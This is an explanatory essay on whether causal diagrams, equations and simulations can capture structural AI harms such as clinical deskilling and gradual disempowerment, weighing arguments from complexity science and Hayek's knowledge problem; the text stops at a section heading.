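# Can any model capture the emergent structural harms of AI?

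## What structural harms are and what it would mean to capture them

Structural harms from artificial intelligence (AI) arise from how AI changes incentives, power and dependence across a society, rather than from a single malfunction or misuse. Examples include the loss of human skills, the concentration of economic power in a few firms and the decay of shared standards of evidence. The broadest example is gradual disempowerment, a hypothesis that Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out in 2025. Under this hypothesis, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. Some researchers try to describe such processes with diagrams, equations and simulations. Others doubt that any model of a society can do what its builders hope, and much of that doubt predates current AI.

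### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that policy analysts were sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse is harm from a person who uses a system unethically, for instance to fake a politician's voice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories focus on the last step of the causal chain, which is the system that failed or the person who did wrong. A structural perspective also considers earlier steps, including how a technology shapes the situation in which people make decisions and how that situation shapes the technology. Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. According to one prominent but still contested interpretation, interlocking timetables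 pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so widened the war, although the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

In practice, a harm is structural if changing any one agent would have left the level of risk roughly the same. By contrast, a more careful engineer might have prevented an accident, and a timely arrest might have prevented misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural harm to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope grew so steep than which skier set it off. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines structural harms as those that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. The paper concentrates on other risks, partly because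 addressing structural ones often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply.

The category of structural harm has blurry edges. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' and were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. The death was an accident, but it had structural causes. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone conclude that structure is a perspective one can take on any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. In a later comment under the post, its author even doubted that the category was worth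 the abstraction, since things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture. "Structural harm" is still a usable name for cases where incentives are the main cause, as long as nobody expects a sharp border.

Structural harm also differs from "systemic risk" as the European Union's AI Act uses the phrase. The Act's definition depends on the scale of the damage that general-purpose models can do, so a large enough misuse would qualify.

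### Why these harms are diffuse

A structural harm has many contributors, all of whom may have behaved well. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) points out that technical research can damage society without any agent acting unethically. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, compare this to the 2008 financial crisis, which grew out of lending and trading decisions that looked reasonable at each bank. Such harms are called emergent because they come from the interaction of a system's parts and are not visible in any part alone. Responsibility is spread over so many actors that ordinary accountability is hard to apply.

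Delay makes matters worse. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 academic documents for *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* and concluded that such risks rarely have a single source and tend to accumulate gradually. They recorded what the literature claims without judging whether the claims are plausible. Some harms do happen quickly. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which Grey and Segerie also cite, trading algorithms reacted to one another and drove down the American stock market within minutes.

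Structural harms often have no clear victim. In *Beyond the Individual*, the legal scholar Smuha (2021) distinguishes harm to an individual, to a group and to society, and argues that societal harm cannot be reduced to the other two. We can name the person wrongfully prosecuted after a faulty face match, but not a particular victim of the erosion of the rule of law. That erosion also has no clear starting date, whereas *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (2022) says that Western ideas of harm are anchored to one person, one action and one discrete moment. *Collective societal risks*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), finds that EU rules target technical faults, illegal content and identifiable injured people, and so miss effects that build up through repeated use of lawful products.

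### A running example

Suppose the doctors in a hospital start giving routine scans to an AI system. The system is quick and usually right, so each decision to use it is sensible. But the doctors now read fewer scans themselves and get worse at it. The next doubtful scan looks harder than it would have a year earlier, so they give that one to the system too. In this pattern, people delegate a task, lose the skill to do it unaided, and therefore delegate more.

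*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes this kind of deskilling in nearly the same terms, saying that each act of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, but together they wear away the skill. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes the cycle in firms, where efficiency gains drive adoption, adoption drives deskilling, and deskilling deepens reliance on the technology. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, cite a study in which experienced endoscopists found 21% fewer precancerous growths, in relative terms, when they went back to working without AI after using it for twelve weeks. This supports the claim that less practice leads to less skill, but it does not show that less skilled doctors then delegate more.

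The example passes Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, because one conscientious doctor who insists on reading her own scans protects her skill but changes almost nothing about the department, its staffing or the training of the next intake.

### Three kinds of model

In *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, Pilditch (2024) complains that discussions of overreliance on AI focus on the final state of dependence and neglect the chain of events that leads to it. Researchers use models to try to describe that chain.

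A *causal loop diagram* is a map of variables joined by arrows. A plus on an arrow means that the two variables move in the same direction, and a minus means that they move in opposite directions. In the hospital's diagram, a minus arrow runs from delegation to practice, a plus arrow from practice to skill, and a minus arrow from skill back to delegation. Together they form a feedback loop, a circle of causes. A loop with an even number of minuses is reinforcing, which means it amplifies a change, and a loop with an odd number is balancing, which means it counteracts the change. The hospital's loop has two minuses, so it is reinforcing. If the head of department responds to falling skill with compulsory unaided sessions, she adds a second loop with one minus, which is balancing. The diagram contains no quantities, so it cannot show which loop will have the stronger effect.

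A *stock-and-flow model* adds the quantities. A stock is an accumulated amount, and flows are the rates that fill and drain it. Let S be the doctors' skill, from 0 to 1, let D be the share of scans they delegate, and let A be the AI's performance on the same scale as S. A minimal version is then:

dS/dt = a(1 − D)(1 − S) − bDS

dD/dt = cD(1 − D)(A − S)

The first line describes the stock of skill. Learning adds to it, but doctors learn only from the scans they still read (1 − D), and they learn more slowly as they near mastery (1 − S). Forgetting reduces it, and increases with delegation. In the second line, delegation rises while the AI outperforms the doctors and falls while they outperform it. The constants a, b and c set how fast doctors learn, forget and change their habits.

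If a equals b, and skill starts at 0.7 and delegation at 0.3, learning and forgetting cancel, so skill would stay at 0.7 if delegation never changed. When delegation can change, the result depends on how good the AI is. With an AI at 0.6, the doctors do better than the machine, so they delegate less, practise more and approach full skill. With a better AI, at 0.8, they delegate more and their skill falls towards zero.

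Average performance over all scans, however, starts at 0.73 with the stronger AI, compared with 0.70 without AI, and ends at 0.80, when the AI reads every scan. It rises throughout if habits change much faster than skills. Without AI, the doctors' performance would eventually have approached 1. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a related pair of equations and proves that short-run gains can hide a long-run loss of this kind.

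An *agent-based model* replaces the average doctor with, say, five hundred individual ones, each with her own skill level and colleagues. Each doctor hands a scan to the system if it has recently done better than she has, or if most of her colleagues would hand it over. She gains a little skill from every scan she reads and loses a little for every one she doesn't. Trainees replace doctors who retire and learn from those who remain. The modeller runs the simulation many times, because chance events differ from run to run, and observes how the department as a whole changes. This can reveal problems that an average hides, such as a department whose mean skill looks healthy only because of a few experts who are all close to retirement. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) proposes simulations of this kind for AI's structural risks, but warns that a model with too many agents and too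 much complexity stops being useful. It aims to find general principles rather than replicate reality.

Writing a model as equations or as a simulation can change its result. Park and colleagues modeled one mechanism of skill loss both ways. In their equations, full human skill is a stable state until AI capability reaches 1.0, the level of full human capability. In their simulation, skill collapsed at about 0.85 because random fluctuations tipped individuals into dependence early.

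### Four meanings of "capture"

Capturing the hospital's problem could mean identifying the harm and its causes, predicting the harm's timing and size, ranking the remedies, or helping someone detect the loss while it is happening. A model's success at one of these is weak evidence that it will succeed at another.

The loop diagram is used to name causes. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) describes a loop much like the hospital's, which it labels a theoretical model. More capable AI lowers the threshold at which people delegate, so they practice less, and their weaker capacity lowers the threshold again. If every arrow is real, the loop names the causes correctly, but it doesn't show whether the damage takes two years or forty.

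Prediction would mean saying, for instance, in which year half the doctors could no longer cope with a system outage. A modeller would need values for a, b and c, and the future course of A, to do that. Huang and Vishnoi state that their model is meant to show qualitative dynamics and is not a calibrated account of human behaviour, so they are not attempting such a prediction. Conversely, a straight line through ten years of test scores may forecast the eleventh quite well without explaining why scores are falling.

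A model may be able to rank remedies without exact values for all its parameters. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests deliberately leaving some tasks to people to maintain their skills, even though this is slightly less efficient. If that worked better than an annual refresher course at every plausible speed of forgetting, the hospital could choose it without knowing the speed. Huang and Vishnoi study three other remedies: users who cut back on delegation faster when the AI does worse, an added cost on delegation, and penalties for AI-made work that a teacher detects. Each one widens the range of starting points from which learners keep their skill. This shows that each remedy helps, but ranking them would also require knowing how much skill each one saves and what it costs.

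Detection depends on measuring the right thing. *AI as Teammate* calls deskilling the most visible of the training failures it discusses, because assessments that used to show competence begin to show decline. But the decline shows up only where someone still tests doctors without the AI. A hospital that records only output would see a rise from 0.73 to 0.80 and take it as an improvement. Even the crudest of the three models is useful here, since it shows that unaided skill is the quantity to test. A falling score could also come from harder cases or a weaker intake, however, so detecting a decline does not establish its cause. For society as a whole, Kilian proposes an index of warning signs, built from data on AI's spread, integration, regulation and the dependence it creates.

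### The claims in dispute

The strong claim is that no model captures structural harms in any of these senses. On this view, the map omits a causal link that turns out to matter, the forecast fails, the ranking of remedies repeats the map's errors, and the indicators track an outdated problem. No school of thought defends the whole claim, which combines separate arguments, many of them from people who were not writing about AI.

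A moderate claim is that models yield patterns but not forecasts. A pattern prediction gives the kind of outcome to expect under given conditions, but not its date, size or details. For the hospital, it might be that if delegation follows performance and unused skills fade, departments will drift towards one of two extremes, with few settling in between. That prediction is testable, but it isn't specific enough to plan a staffing budget.

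The defence of modelling is that even imperfect models improve reasoning, because they make people state assumptions that would otherwise stay vague and can reveal feedbacks that nobody had noticed. Kilian holds something close to both this defence and the moderate claim. He grants that measuring structural risk seems "implausible or, at the very least, difficult and imprecise", and that nobody is likely to foresee specific effects well enough, but he still expects maps of the plausible paths to guide decisions. The two positions are compatible, but they need different evidence. The moderate claim is about how well models fit societies. The defence could hold even if the fit is poor, as long as the people who build or use a model reason better afterwards than they would have without it.

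## Arguments from complexity: what cannot be worked out in advance

Much of the case against modelling structural harms comes from complexity science, which studies systems of many interacting parts, such as ant colonies, cities and financial markets. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, count AI systems and their surroundings among these, and hold that such systems entail "inherent unpredictability". *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that regulatory rules that sort AI systems by level of risk rest on the assumption that regulators can list the possible harms in advance, and that this assumption is untenable where risk arises from interactions rather than from a product itself.

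"Unpredictable", however, can mean several things. A forecaster may not know the system's present state precisely enough. She may know it perfectly but have no faster way to get the answer than simulating every step. Or her model may leave out something that turns out to matter. Any of these problems can occur without the others.

### Small errors that grow

Repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) is a standard example of chaos, although nothing in the rule is random. Starting values of 0.300 and 0.301 give 0.994 and 0.996 after three steps. After eight steps they give 0.448 and 0.719, and from then on knowing one sequence is almost no help in guessing the other.

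We can see why by writing x as the square of the sine of an angle. The rule then doubles the angle at every step, so it also doubles any error in the angle. The error in x grows faster at some steps than at others, but on average it doubles too. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so each thousandfold improvement in measuring the starting point adds only about ten steps of useful forecast.

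In his 2005 lecture *Restricted Complexity, General Complexity*, the French sociologist Edgar Morin argued from sensitivity to initial conditions that determinism holds in principle but is "inoperative", because nobody can know the initial state exhaustively. He pointed out that even the solar system is chaotic over millions of years.

But the same rule is very predictable over the long run. As the angle keeps doubling (and folding back whenever it passes 90 degrees), its values spread evenly between 0 and 90. The value of x is above 0.9 when the angle is above 71.6 degrees, and the remaining 18.4 degrees make up 20.5% of the range. So for almost any starting point, x spends about 20.5% of its time above 0.9 in the long run. One exception is 0.75, where x never changes. Someone who can't predict whether x will be above 0.9 at step 50 can still predict how often it will be above 0.9 over many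 steps. The economist Friedrich Hayek called this kind of forecast a pattern prediction, and thought theories of complex phenomena could offer it.

She can also say what would change the pattern. Suppose that values above 0.9 do damage and a regulator can lower the multiplier from 4 to 3.6. The largest value that 3.6x(1 − x) can take is 0.9, so the damage stops from the next step on, even though the sequence is still chaotic. People can therefore rank remedies for a chaotic system without being able to predict far in advance when damage would occur.

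All this depends on knowing the rule exactly and on the rule staying the same, and nobody knows such a rule for a society. It is also unclear whether structural harms are chaotic. The hospital's two equations cannot be, because smooth equations of that type need at least three variables to produce chaos, but they do have a tipping point. If skill again starts at 0.7, an AI that performs at 0.71 moves the department towards complete dependence, while one at 0.69 lets it return to full skill. A tiny error in measuring the AI's performance can therefore reverse the forecast near the tipping point, though a rough measurement would be enough for an AI at 0.5 or 0.9.

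### Processes with no shortcut

Writing x as an angle also provides a shortcut. Instead of applying the rule a million times to find x after a million steps, one can multiply the starting angle by two to the power of a million and take the sine squared. This requires knowing the starting angle to some 300,000 decimal places. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued from the 1980s onwards that many processes have no shortcut, and he called them computationally irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, explain that for such a process, no algorithm can find the state after a million steps faster than working through all million.

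Wolfram's main examples were cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, which all update at once. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations, and a rule must assign a 0 or a 1 to each, which makes 256 possible rules. Under some of them the row soon goes blank or repeats itself. Others generate patterns that look random, or a mixture of order and disorder. One of them, rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can, given a suitable starting row, so there is no general shortcut for predicting its later rows. According to Israeli and Goldenfeld, Wolfram suggested that we have difficulty modelling complex systems because some systems in nature are irreducible.

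Better measurement doesn't overcome irreducibility. A forecaster can know a row of zeros and ones perfectly, because it has no hidden decimal places, and still have to go through every step. Irreducibility rules out formulas that skip ahead, but it doesn't rule out simulation. A computer that takes each step faster than the world does will still finish before the events happen, and a simulated year in the hospital takes a fraction of a second. The argument would be far more damaging if a useful simulation had to track every detail of the hospital, down to conversations in the corridor, because simulating a year might then take as long as living through it. Nobody has proved that societies are irreducible, and either way, how well people can forecast social outcomes has to be tested by experiment.

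### Emergence that a simulation can reach

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau proposed that a system-wide pattern is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules the system's parts follow and from outside conditions, but only by simulation. Simulation can therefore model emergence in this sense. One cannot infer such a pattern by inspecting the parts or solve for it on paper, which is a reason to build agent-based models.

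Kolt and colleagues use a definition of this weaker sort, taken from the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. Simon wrote that inferring the properties of the whole from the parts and the laws of their interaction is "not a trivial matter", but he did not call it impossible.

A property is strongly emergent if nobody could derive it from the parts and their interactions, even with unlimited computing power. Philosophers usually give consciousness as the candidate. If AI's structural harms were strongly emergent, no simulation that starts from individuals would produce them. *Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence* (Kondor, Hafez and colleagues, 2024) briefly mentions strong emergence as one reason risk assessments can miss unexpected behaviour, but does not work through an example of a strongly emergent AI risk.

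Morin also seems to describe strong emergence, since he says that no one can deduce what emerges from the qualities of the parts. But his example is water, which has properties that hydrogen and oxygen lack when separate. This shows that the parts in isolation do not reveal the whole. It does not count against a simulation, which also includes how the parts fit together. In the hospital, strong emergence would mean that a complete record of every doctor, scan and roster did not settle whether the department had lost its skill, which is hard to believe.

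Still, Bedau's definition is less useful to modellers than it seems, because a simulation derives the real pattern only if its rules and conditions are right. A simulation with the wrong rules or conditions will also produce emergent patterns, and they may look just as realistic.

### What every model leaves out

The South African philosopher Paul Cilliers argued in *Why We Cannot Know Complex Things Completely* (2002) and other writings that complex systems are incompressible, meaning that no description simpler than the system keeps everything that shapes its behaviour. A model has to be simpler than the system to be useful, so every model leaves something out. In a machine with few interactions, small omissions would cause small errors. But a complex system is nonlinear, meaning that its effects are not proportional to their causes. A modeller therefore cannot tell from the size of an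 omission how large an error it will cause, and may find out only afterwards whether it mattered.

*AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* applies a related idea, the "ethics of complexity", to trading. A programmer at an investment firm responds to the information around her and cannot know the mechanism that drives the market as a whole, let alone how her algorithm will interact with everyone else's. The paper concludes that an ethics that judges people by the harm they could have foreseen is poorly suited to such cases.

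Modellers readily admit that every model is incomplete. The damaging part of Cilliers's argument is that nobody can say beforehand which omissions are safe. The two models of skill loss by Park and colleagues illustrate this. Their equations left out random fluctuations, which looks like a harmless simplification, and they discovered only when they built the simulation that the fluctuations bring the collapse forward.

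A modeller can always respond to the charge that a factor is missing by adding it and running the model again to see whether the result changes. This defence can settle many disputes about details, but it works only for factors that somebody has thought of. It leaves structural uncertainty, which is doubt about which variables and equations belong in a model at all.

The argument also applies to the alternatives to modelling. Incompressibility is a property of the system, so every account of the system leaves something out, whether it is in equations or in words. A minister's hunch about AI and employment is incomplete too, as is a historian's analogy with the industrial revolution, and neither usually comes with a list of what is missing. Incompressibility is therefore no reason to prefer unaided judgement to a model. Cilliers did not want people to stop modelling. He thought that knowledge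 of complex systems is provisional, and that whoever decides what to leave out should take responsibility for the choice.

### Predictable at a coarser grain

Sometimes leaving out detail is provably safe. An office contains about 10²⁵ molecules of air. *Prediction* (2010) points out that each one follows a chaotic path that nobody could forecast beyond a few collisions. Yet engineers easily calculate the air's pressure and temperature by coarse-graining, which means replacing fine detail with a few summary quantities that follow rules of their own.

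Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether this also works for cellular automata, including those that Wolfram believed to be irreducible. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, used a fixed method to give each block a single value, and searched for a new rule for how the blocks change. For every possible starting row, running the original automaton and then summarising the result as blocks had to give the same answer as summarising first and then running the new rule.

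One success was rule 146, whose output looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a block keeps its 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1, so solid stretches of ones shrink from both ends at a steady rate. Predicting the fine pattern of rule 146 still requires running it, but one can calculate exactly when each long stretch will disappear. Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. They did not know whether they failed on the other 16 for some deep reason or because their computers were too slow.

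Israeli and Goldenfeld's finding that some irreducible systems can be predicted at a coarser level of description is a good reply to the claim that such systems are beyond prediction, but people have read too much into it. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) concludes that a predictive theory "may simply depend on finding the right level for describing the system". It cites rule 110, which it says became much simpler and predictable. But in the simpler version of rule 110, a block counts as 1 only if it contains the pattern 01010, which the rule never generates. Every block therefore goes to 0 after one step and stays there, so the forecast is correct but uninformative. Rule 110 was also the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be proven irreducible. Rule 146 has a more informative summary, but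 they had no proof that it is irreducible. They did show that an irreducible system can have an informative summary, by joining rules 110 and 128 in one automaton whose two halves don't affect each other. Anyone who disregards the half that follows rule 110 can predict the rest, but few social systems divide so cleanly into independent parts.

AI development has a similar gap between what can be predicted and what people want to know. Kolt and colleagues note that a language model's average error in training falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, computing power and size. The particular abilities a model gains are much harder to predict. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions that Terence Tao, a mathematician, had expected to "resist AIs for several years at least". The hospital's equations depend on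 the machine's performance on scans, which is one such ability, so the smooth curve is of limited use for them.

Some human behaviour has a workable coarse description. In their critical essay *For a heterodox computational social science*, Törnberg and Uitermark (2021) accept that complexity models capture traffic jams and pedestrian flows well, because what people think and mean plays little part in them. Nobody has shown that such a description exists for a whole society, or for a process as broad as gradual disempowerment.

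Coarse-graining also assumes a fixed set of ingredients. This is true of an automaton, whose cells only ever hold zeros and ones, but societies keep inventing new kinds of actors. Morin recalls the change from bands of a few hundred people, without cities, states or farming, to societies with armies, social classes and organised religion. A model of the bands might have included the supply of game, but not taxation. AI may bring a similar change. If firms let AI agents hire, trade and lobby with little supervision, a model whose only actors are people, companies and governments will leave out a participant, even if its numbers are accurate. Gradual disempowerment is largely a hypothesis about this kind of change in who participates. The objection is weaker over short periods. A hospital planning three years ahead can reasonably assume that it will still consist of doctors, patients and machines.

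### Restricted and general complexity

Morin thought that complexity science had failed to take such novelty seriously. He distinguished general complexity from restricted complexity, which he associated with the Santa Fe Institute, the American research centre founded in 1984 that made "complex systems" a field. Researchers who take the restricted approach use the word "complex" for systems with very many interactions and feedbacks, and try to find the laws of those systems. Morin granted that this brought important advances in modelling, but he thought it kept the ideals of classical science and recognised complexity only by "decomplexifying" it.

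General complexity starts from the premise that every system is complex, so people need to organise knowledge differently. They move back and forth between a whole and its parts instead of explaining the whole by its parts. They also keep objects in their context and include the observer in the account. Morin did not offer this as a method to be applied automatically. He drew from it what he called the ecology of action: once an action enters its surroundings, it escapes the intentions of whoever took it, so people should treat decisions as bets and be ready to correct them.

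Morin's example is the Aswan dam in Egypt, built to regulate the Nile and supply electricity. The dam held back silt that had fertilised the valley, and farmers abandoned their fields for overcrowded cities such as Cairo. It also held back fish that people had eaten, and silt piling up behind it began to weaken the structure. Morin blames decisions made in purely technical and economic terms, although he does not say that Egypt should have done without the dam. The story is a good warning against narrow models but a much weaker one against models in general, because Morin's own account is a causal map, with arrows from dam to silt, silt to harvests, and harvests to migration. A planner with a wider diagram could have drawn those arrows in advance. General complexity is also hard to test, because it is difficult to say what finding would count against it.

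In *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, an article in the journal *Sociologica*, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) make a similar distinction without using Morin's terms. They separate systems complexity, in which simple components interact to produce surprising patterns, like birds in a flock, from anthropological complexity, the ambiguity and instability of a world that people build out of meanings. They object to simulation as an epistemology, a view of what counts as knowledge. In their account, computers allowed researchers to specify simple agents and watch patterns form, and "complex" then came to mean whatever such programs could generate.

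There is some historical support for this. Li Vigni (2025), in *Computing complex systems*, asks why most complexity institutes have computers as their only in-house research equipment. One reason is that the field inherited its habits from physics. Another is that the institute at Santa Fe had little money for facilities. Neither has much to do with whether simulation suits the study of societies, though a method adopted for unrelated reasons can still work.

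Törnberg and Uitermark make the objection more concrete by discussing Thomas Schelling's segregation model, in which households of two groups slightly prefer neighbours of their own kind and strongly segregated districts result. They value the model as a thought experiment that isolates one mechanism. But it assumes the two groups and their preferences, which a study of a real city would have to explain. They add that presenting segregation as a product of interacting households hides the role of property, race and state power, and makes the outcome look natural. The same objection applies to the hospital model, which assumes that doctors hand over scans when the machine does better, and leaves out who bought the machine and who decided how many doctors to employ.

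A modeller could fairly answer that the hospital model can include purchasing and staffing too. That answer is less convincing for meanings, such as what doctors believe their profession is for. Some researchers now hope to represent these by running simulated people on language models, which can argue about norms and reinterpret them. Törnberg and Uitermark see promise in this, but warn that it makes the agents' behaviour harder to explain. In a traditional simulation the researcher wrote each agent's rule and knows why it acted, whereas the reasons for a language model's choice are spread across billions of parameters. Language models have also been trained on published social science, so simulated people may repeat a famous finding rather than produce it afresh. Törnberg and Uitermark would accept such simulations as a way to raise questions and expose assumptions, but not as authoritative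 pictures of society.

### Advice for AI from the same science

Most researchers who apply complexity science to AI policy do not treat complexity as a reason to give up. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) argues that people have long faced problems with this structure, having had to intervene in ecosystems, economies and public health without being able to predict them in detail. The paper counts simulation among the methods worth carrying over, but admits that they transfer imperfectly.

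Kolt and colleagues recommend that regulators revise rules as conditions change, set thresholds for action that do not require full proof, and be able to act early and on a large scale. Their reasoning is clearest in the preprint, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), which argues that when a risk spreads through connected systems, the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burden of early precautions, such as extra guardrails after worrying interim test results, often only adds up. If the number of affected systems doubled every week, a regulator who waited ten weeks for better evidence would face about a thousand times as many. Kolt and colleagues compare early precautions to lockdowns, which are most useful before a disease has spread and before anyone has complete data.

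The advice fits harms that cascade, like a fault in a widely used trading tool. It fits the hospital less well, because skills fade over years, which leaves time to gather evidence. The reason to act early there is that the doctors who could teach unaided reading will eventually retire. The argument also has a tension, because deciding that a risk will multiply is itself a forecast, and any forecast needs a model, however rough. Kolt and colleagues deal with this by asking regulators to learn the typical patterns of complex systems and to check how closely an AI system is connected to others. In effect, they rely on predicting patterns and give up on predicting dates and sizes.

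Kolt had applied similar thinking in a sole-authored 2024 law review article on "algorithmic black swans", his term for rare and extreme harms from AI. He accepts that nobody can reliably forecast an unknown unknown, but he thinks societies can still prepare. One of his five principles is diversification, which means that regulators should use several strategies whose failures are unrelated, much as an investor spreads money across assets. This is a sensible response to Cilliers's problem, because any model may have left out the thing that matters, and policies that all depend on the same model could then fail together.

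Kondor and colleagues give modelling a larger role. They warn that future outcomes in complex systems can be intractable, and that an intervention based on a risk assessment becomes part of the system being assessed. They still call for models that include long-term feedback, and present a simulation of how algorithms affect the visibility of minorities in social networks. They combine modelling with public participation, partly through "competency groups", small teams of experts and laypeople with different backgrounds.

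Their case study shows why participation might help with omissions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, British authorities used an algorithm to assign school exam grades from statistics on earlier years. Valerie Hafez, a co-author, says in TU Graz's press release on the paper, *Experts Urge Complex Systems Approach to Assess A.I. Risks* (2024), that 40% of students received lower marks than they could reasonably have expected, and that pupils from disadvantaged communities suffered most. The designers had worried about grade inflation, but many responses to the official consultation suggest that teachers were more worried about the long-term effect of an undeservedly low grade on a pupil. Cilliers is right that a modeller cannot always know beforehand which omission will matter, but the teachers seem to have had a fairly good idea in this case.

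## Arguments from dispersed knowledge: what the modeller cannot find out

The teachers who worried about the grading algorithm knew things about their pupils that its designers did not. Friedrich Hayek thought every society has gaps of this kind. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he was answering economists such as Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who held that a central planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. He replied with what is now called the knowledge problem: no board could ever have that information, because it exists only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces held by millions of people.

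### Knowledge that statistics leave out

Hayek was concerned with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as that of a shipper who earns his living by filling half-empty cargo steamers, or an estate agent who knows little except today's opportunities. He granted that a panel of experts might assemble the best scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules. Statistics can lose local knowledge because they lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. A staffing table shows that the hospital has twelve radiologists, but not which of them everyone asks about an odd-looking lung, or that the older scanner blurs one corner of the image.

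Such knowledge also changes constantly. Hayek wrote that goods keep flowing because people make new arrangements every day, with B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver. Until A fails, B may not have decided what to do, and a planner cannot record a decision that nobody has made yet, however good the record-keeping. For that reason, this may be the most durable part of Hayek's case, though he did not develop it as a separate argument.

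Readers of Hayek often add that local knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to put it into words. A radiologist may see that a scan is abnormal before she can say why. The term comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi and does not appear in Hayek's 1945 essay, but Hayek came close to the idea when he noted how much people learn in any job after formal training and how often they rely on rules whose meaning they don't understand.

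Hayek thought that prices largely solve the problem of dispersed knowledge in markets. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, although hardly any of them know why. Structural harms usually have no such price. When a hospital lets its doctors' skills fade, part of the harm falls on future patients and on other hospitals that would have hired those doctors, and the price of the AI system doesn't reflect that part. Someone who cites Hayek against models of structural harm therefore cannot assume that markets will take these harms into account instead.

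### Missing facts and slow computers

A weaker version of the argument is that a society generates too much data for anyone to process. That version loses force as computers get faster. It also differs from computational irreducibility, which is a lack of shortcuts rather than an excess of data. Hayek's 1945 essay gives the weaker version some support, since it mentions the limited span of any one mind. But in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), he said that modern computers should have little trouble deriving a prediction once someone had all the relevant facts, and that the difficulty lay in finding those facts.

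Hayek illustrated this with a ball game between players of roughly equal skill. If we knew each player's attention, perceptions, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment, we could probably predict the result. Nobody can know all that, so we cannot predict the result however well we understand the game. He also quoted Vilfredo Pareto, one of the founders of mathematical economics, who had called it "absurd" to suppose that economists could ascertain all the data his equations required.

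Physicists can often predict how a gas behaves from averages, without facts about individual molecules. Hayek borrowed the mathematician Warren Weaver's term "organized complexity" for systems where averages are not enough, because the outcome also depends on how particular elements are connected. Two radiology departments may have the same average skill, but if everyone in one takes doubtful scans to the same colleague, that department loses more when she leaves.

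*Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on Hayek's methodology, distinguishes the problem of missing data from a "theory problem", in which the model is underspecified and even complete data would not yield a full explanation. The theory problem is a form of structural uncertainty.

### What Hayek allowed

Hayek thought social science could still predict general patterns, if not particular events. Someone who watches an unfamiliar ball game, for example, soon learns what kinds of moves to expect, even if she can't predict the next one. Hayek had developed this idea of pattern prediction in a 1964 essay, *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*. His main example there was Darwin's theory of evolution, which explains how species change without forecasting which species will appear. He admitted that pattern predictions were second best, but insisted that evidence could refute them. He also praised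 algebra for describing the general character of a pattern when the numbers are unknown.

A modeller can use the hospital's two equations in this way. She can derive the drift towards two extremes without measuring anything, as long as the constants are all positive and the AI's performance stays fixed between 0 and 1. There is one balance point between the extremes, where the doctors are exactly as good as the AI and learning offsets forgetting, but almost any disturbance pushes the department away from it. If she found that most departments had stayed at half skill and half delegation for decades, she would have to reject the equations.

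Hayek himself drew bold policy conclusions from a theory of this kind. He thought widespread unemployment came from a mismatch between the goods people demanded and the industries where labour was employed. He conceded that nobody could calculate the wages and prices that would remove the mismatch, but he still predicted that if governments fought unemployment by increasing total spending, it would return once inflation stopped accelerating. So he forecast a direction and rejected a remedy without knowing those wages and prices, which is much of what a modeller of structural harm would like to do.

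One danger of pattern predictions, as the same example shows, is that a modeller can keep a favourite pattern regardless of the data unless they commit to a result that would count against it. Hayek said that his opponents' theory was probably the only one with strong quantitative evidence, but he called it false. He also accepted that economists could not test his own explanation statistically, because they couldn't measure how far actual prices were from the right ones. He did say that a general rise in wages would count against it if the rise caused no unemployment while the money supply stayed constant.

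Hayek's argument therefore rules out detailed forecasts of complex social processes but leaves room for models that describe patterns. It does not justify all modelling, however, and in the same lecture he complained about the publicity for *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report based on a stock-and-flow model of the world economy.

### From planning an economy to detecting a harm

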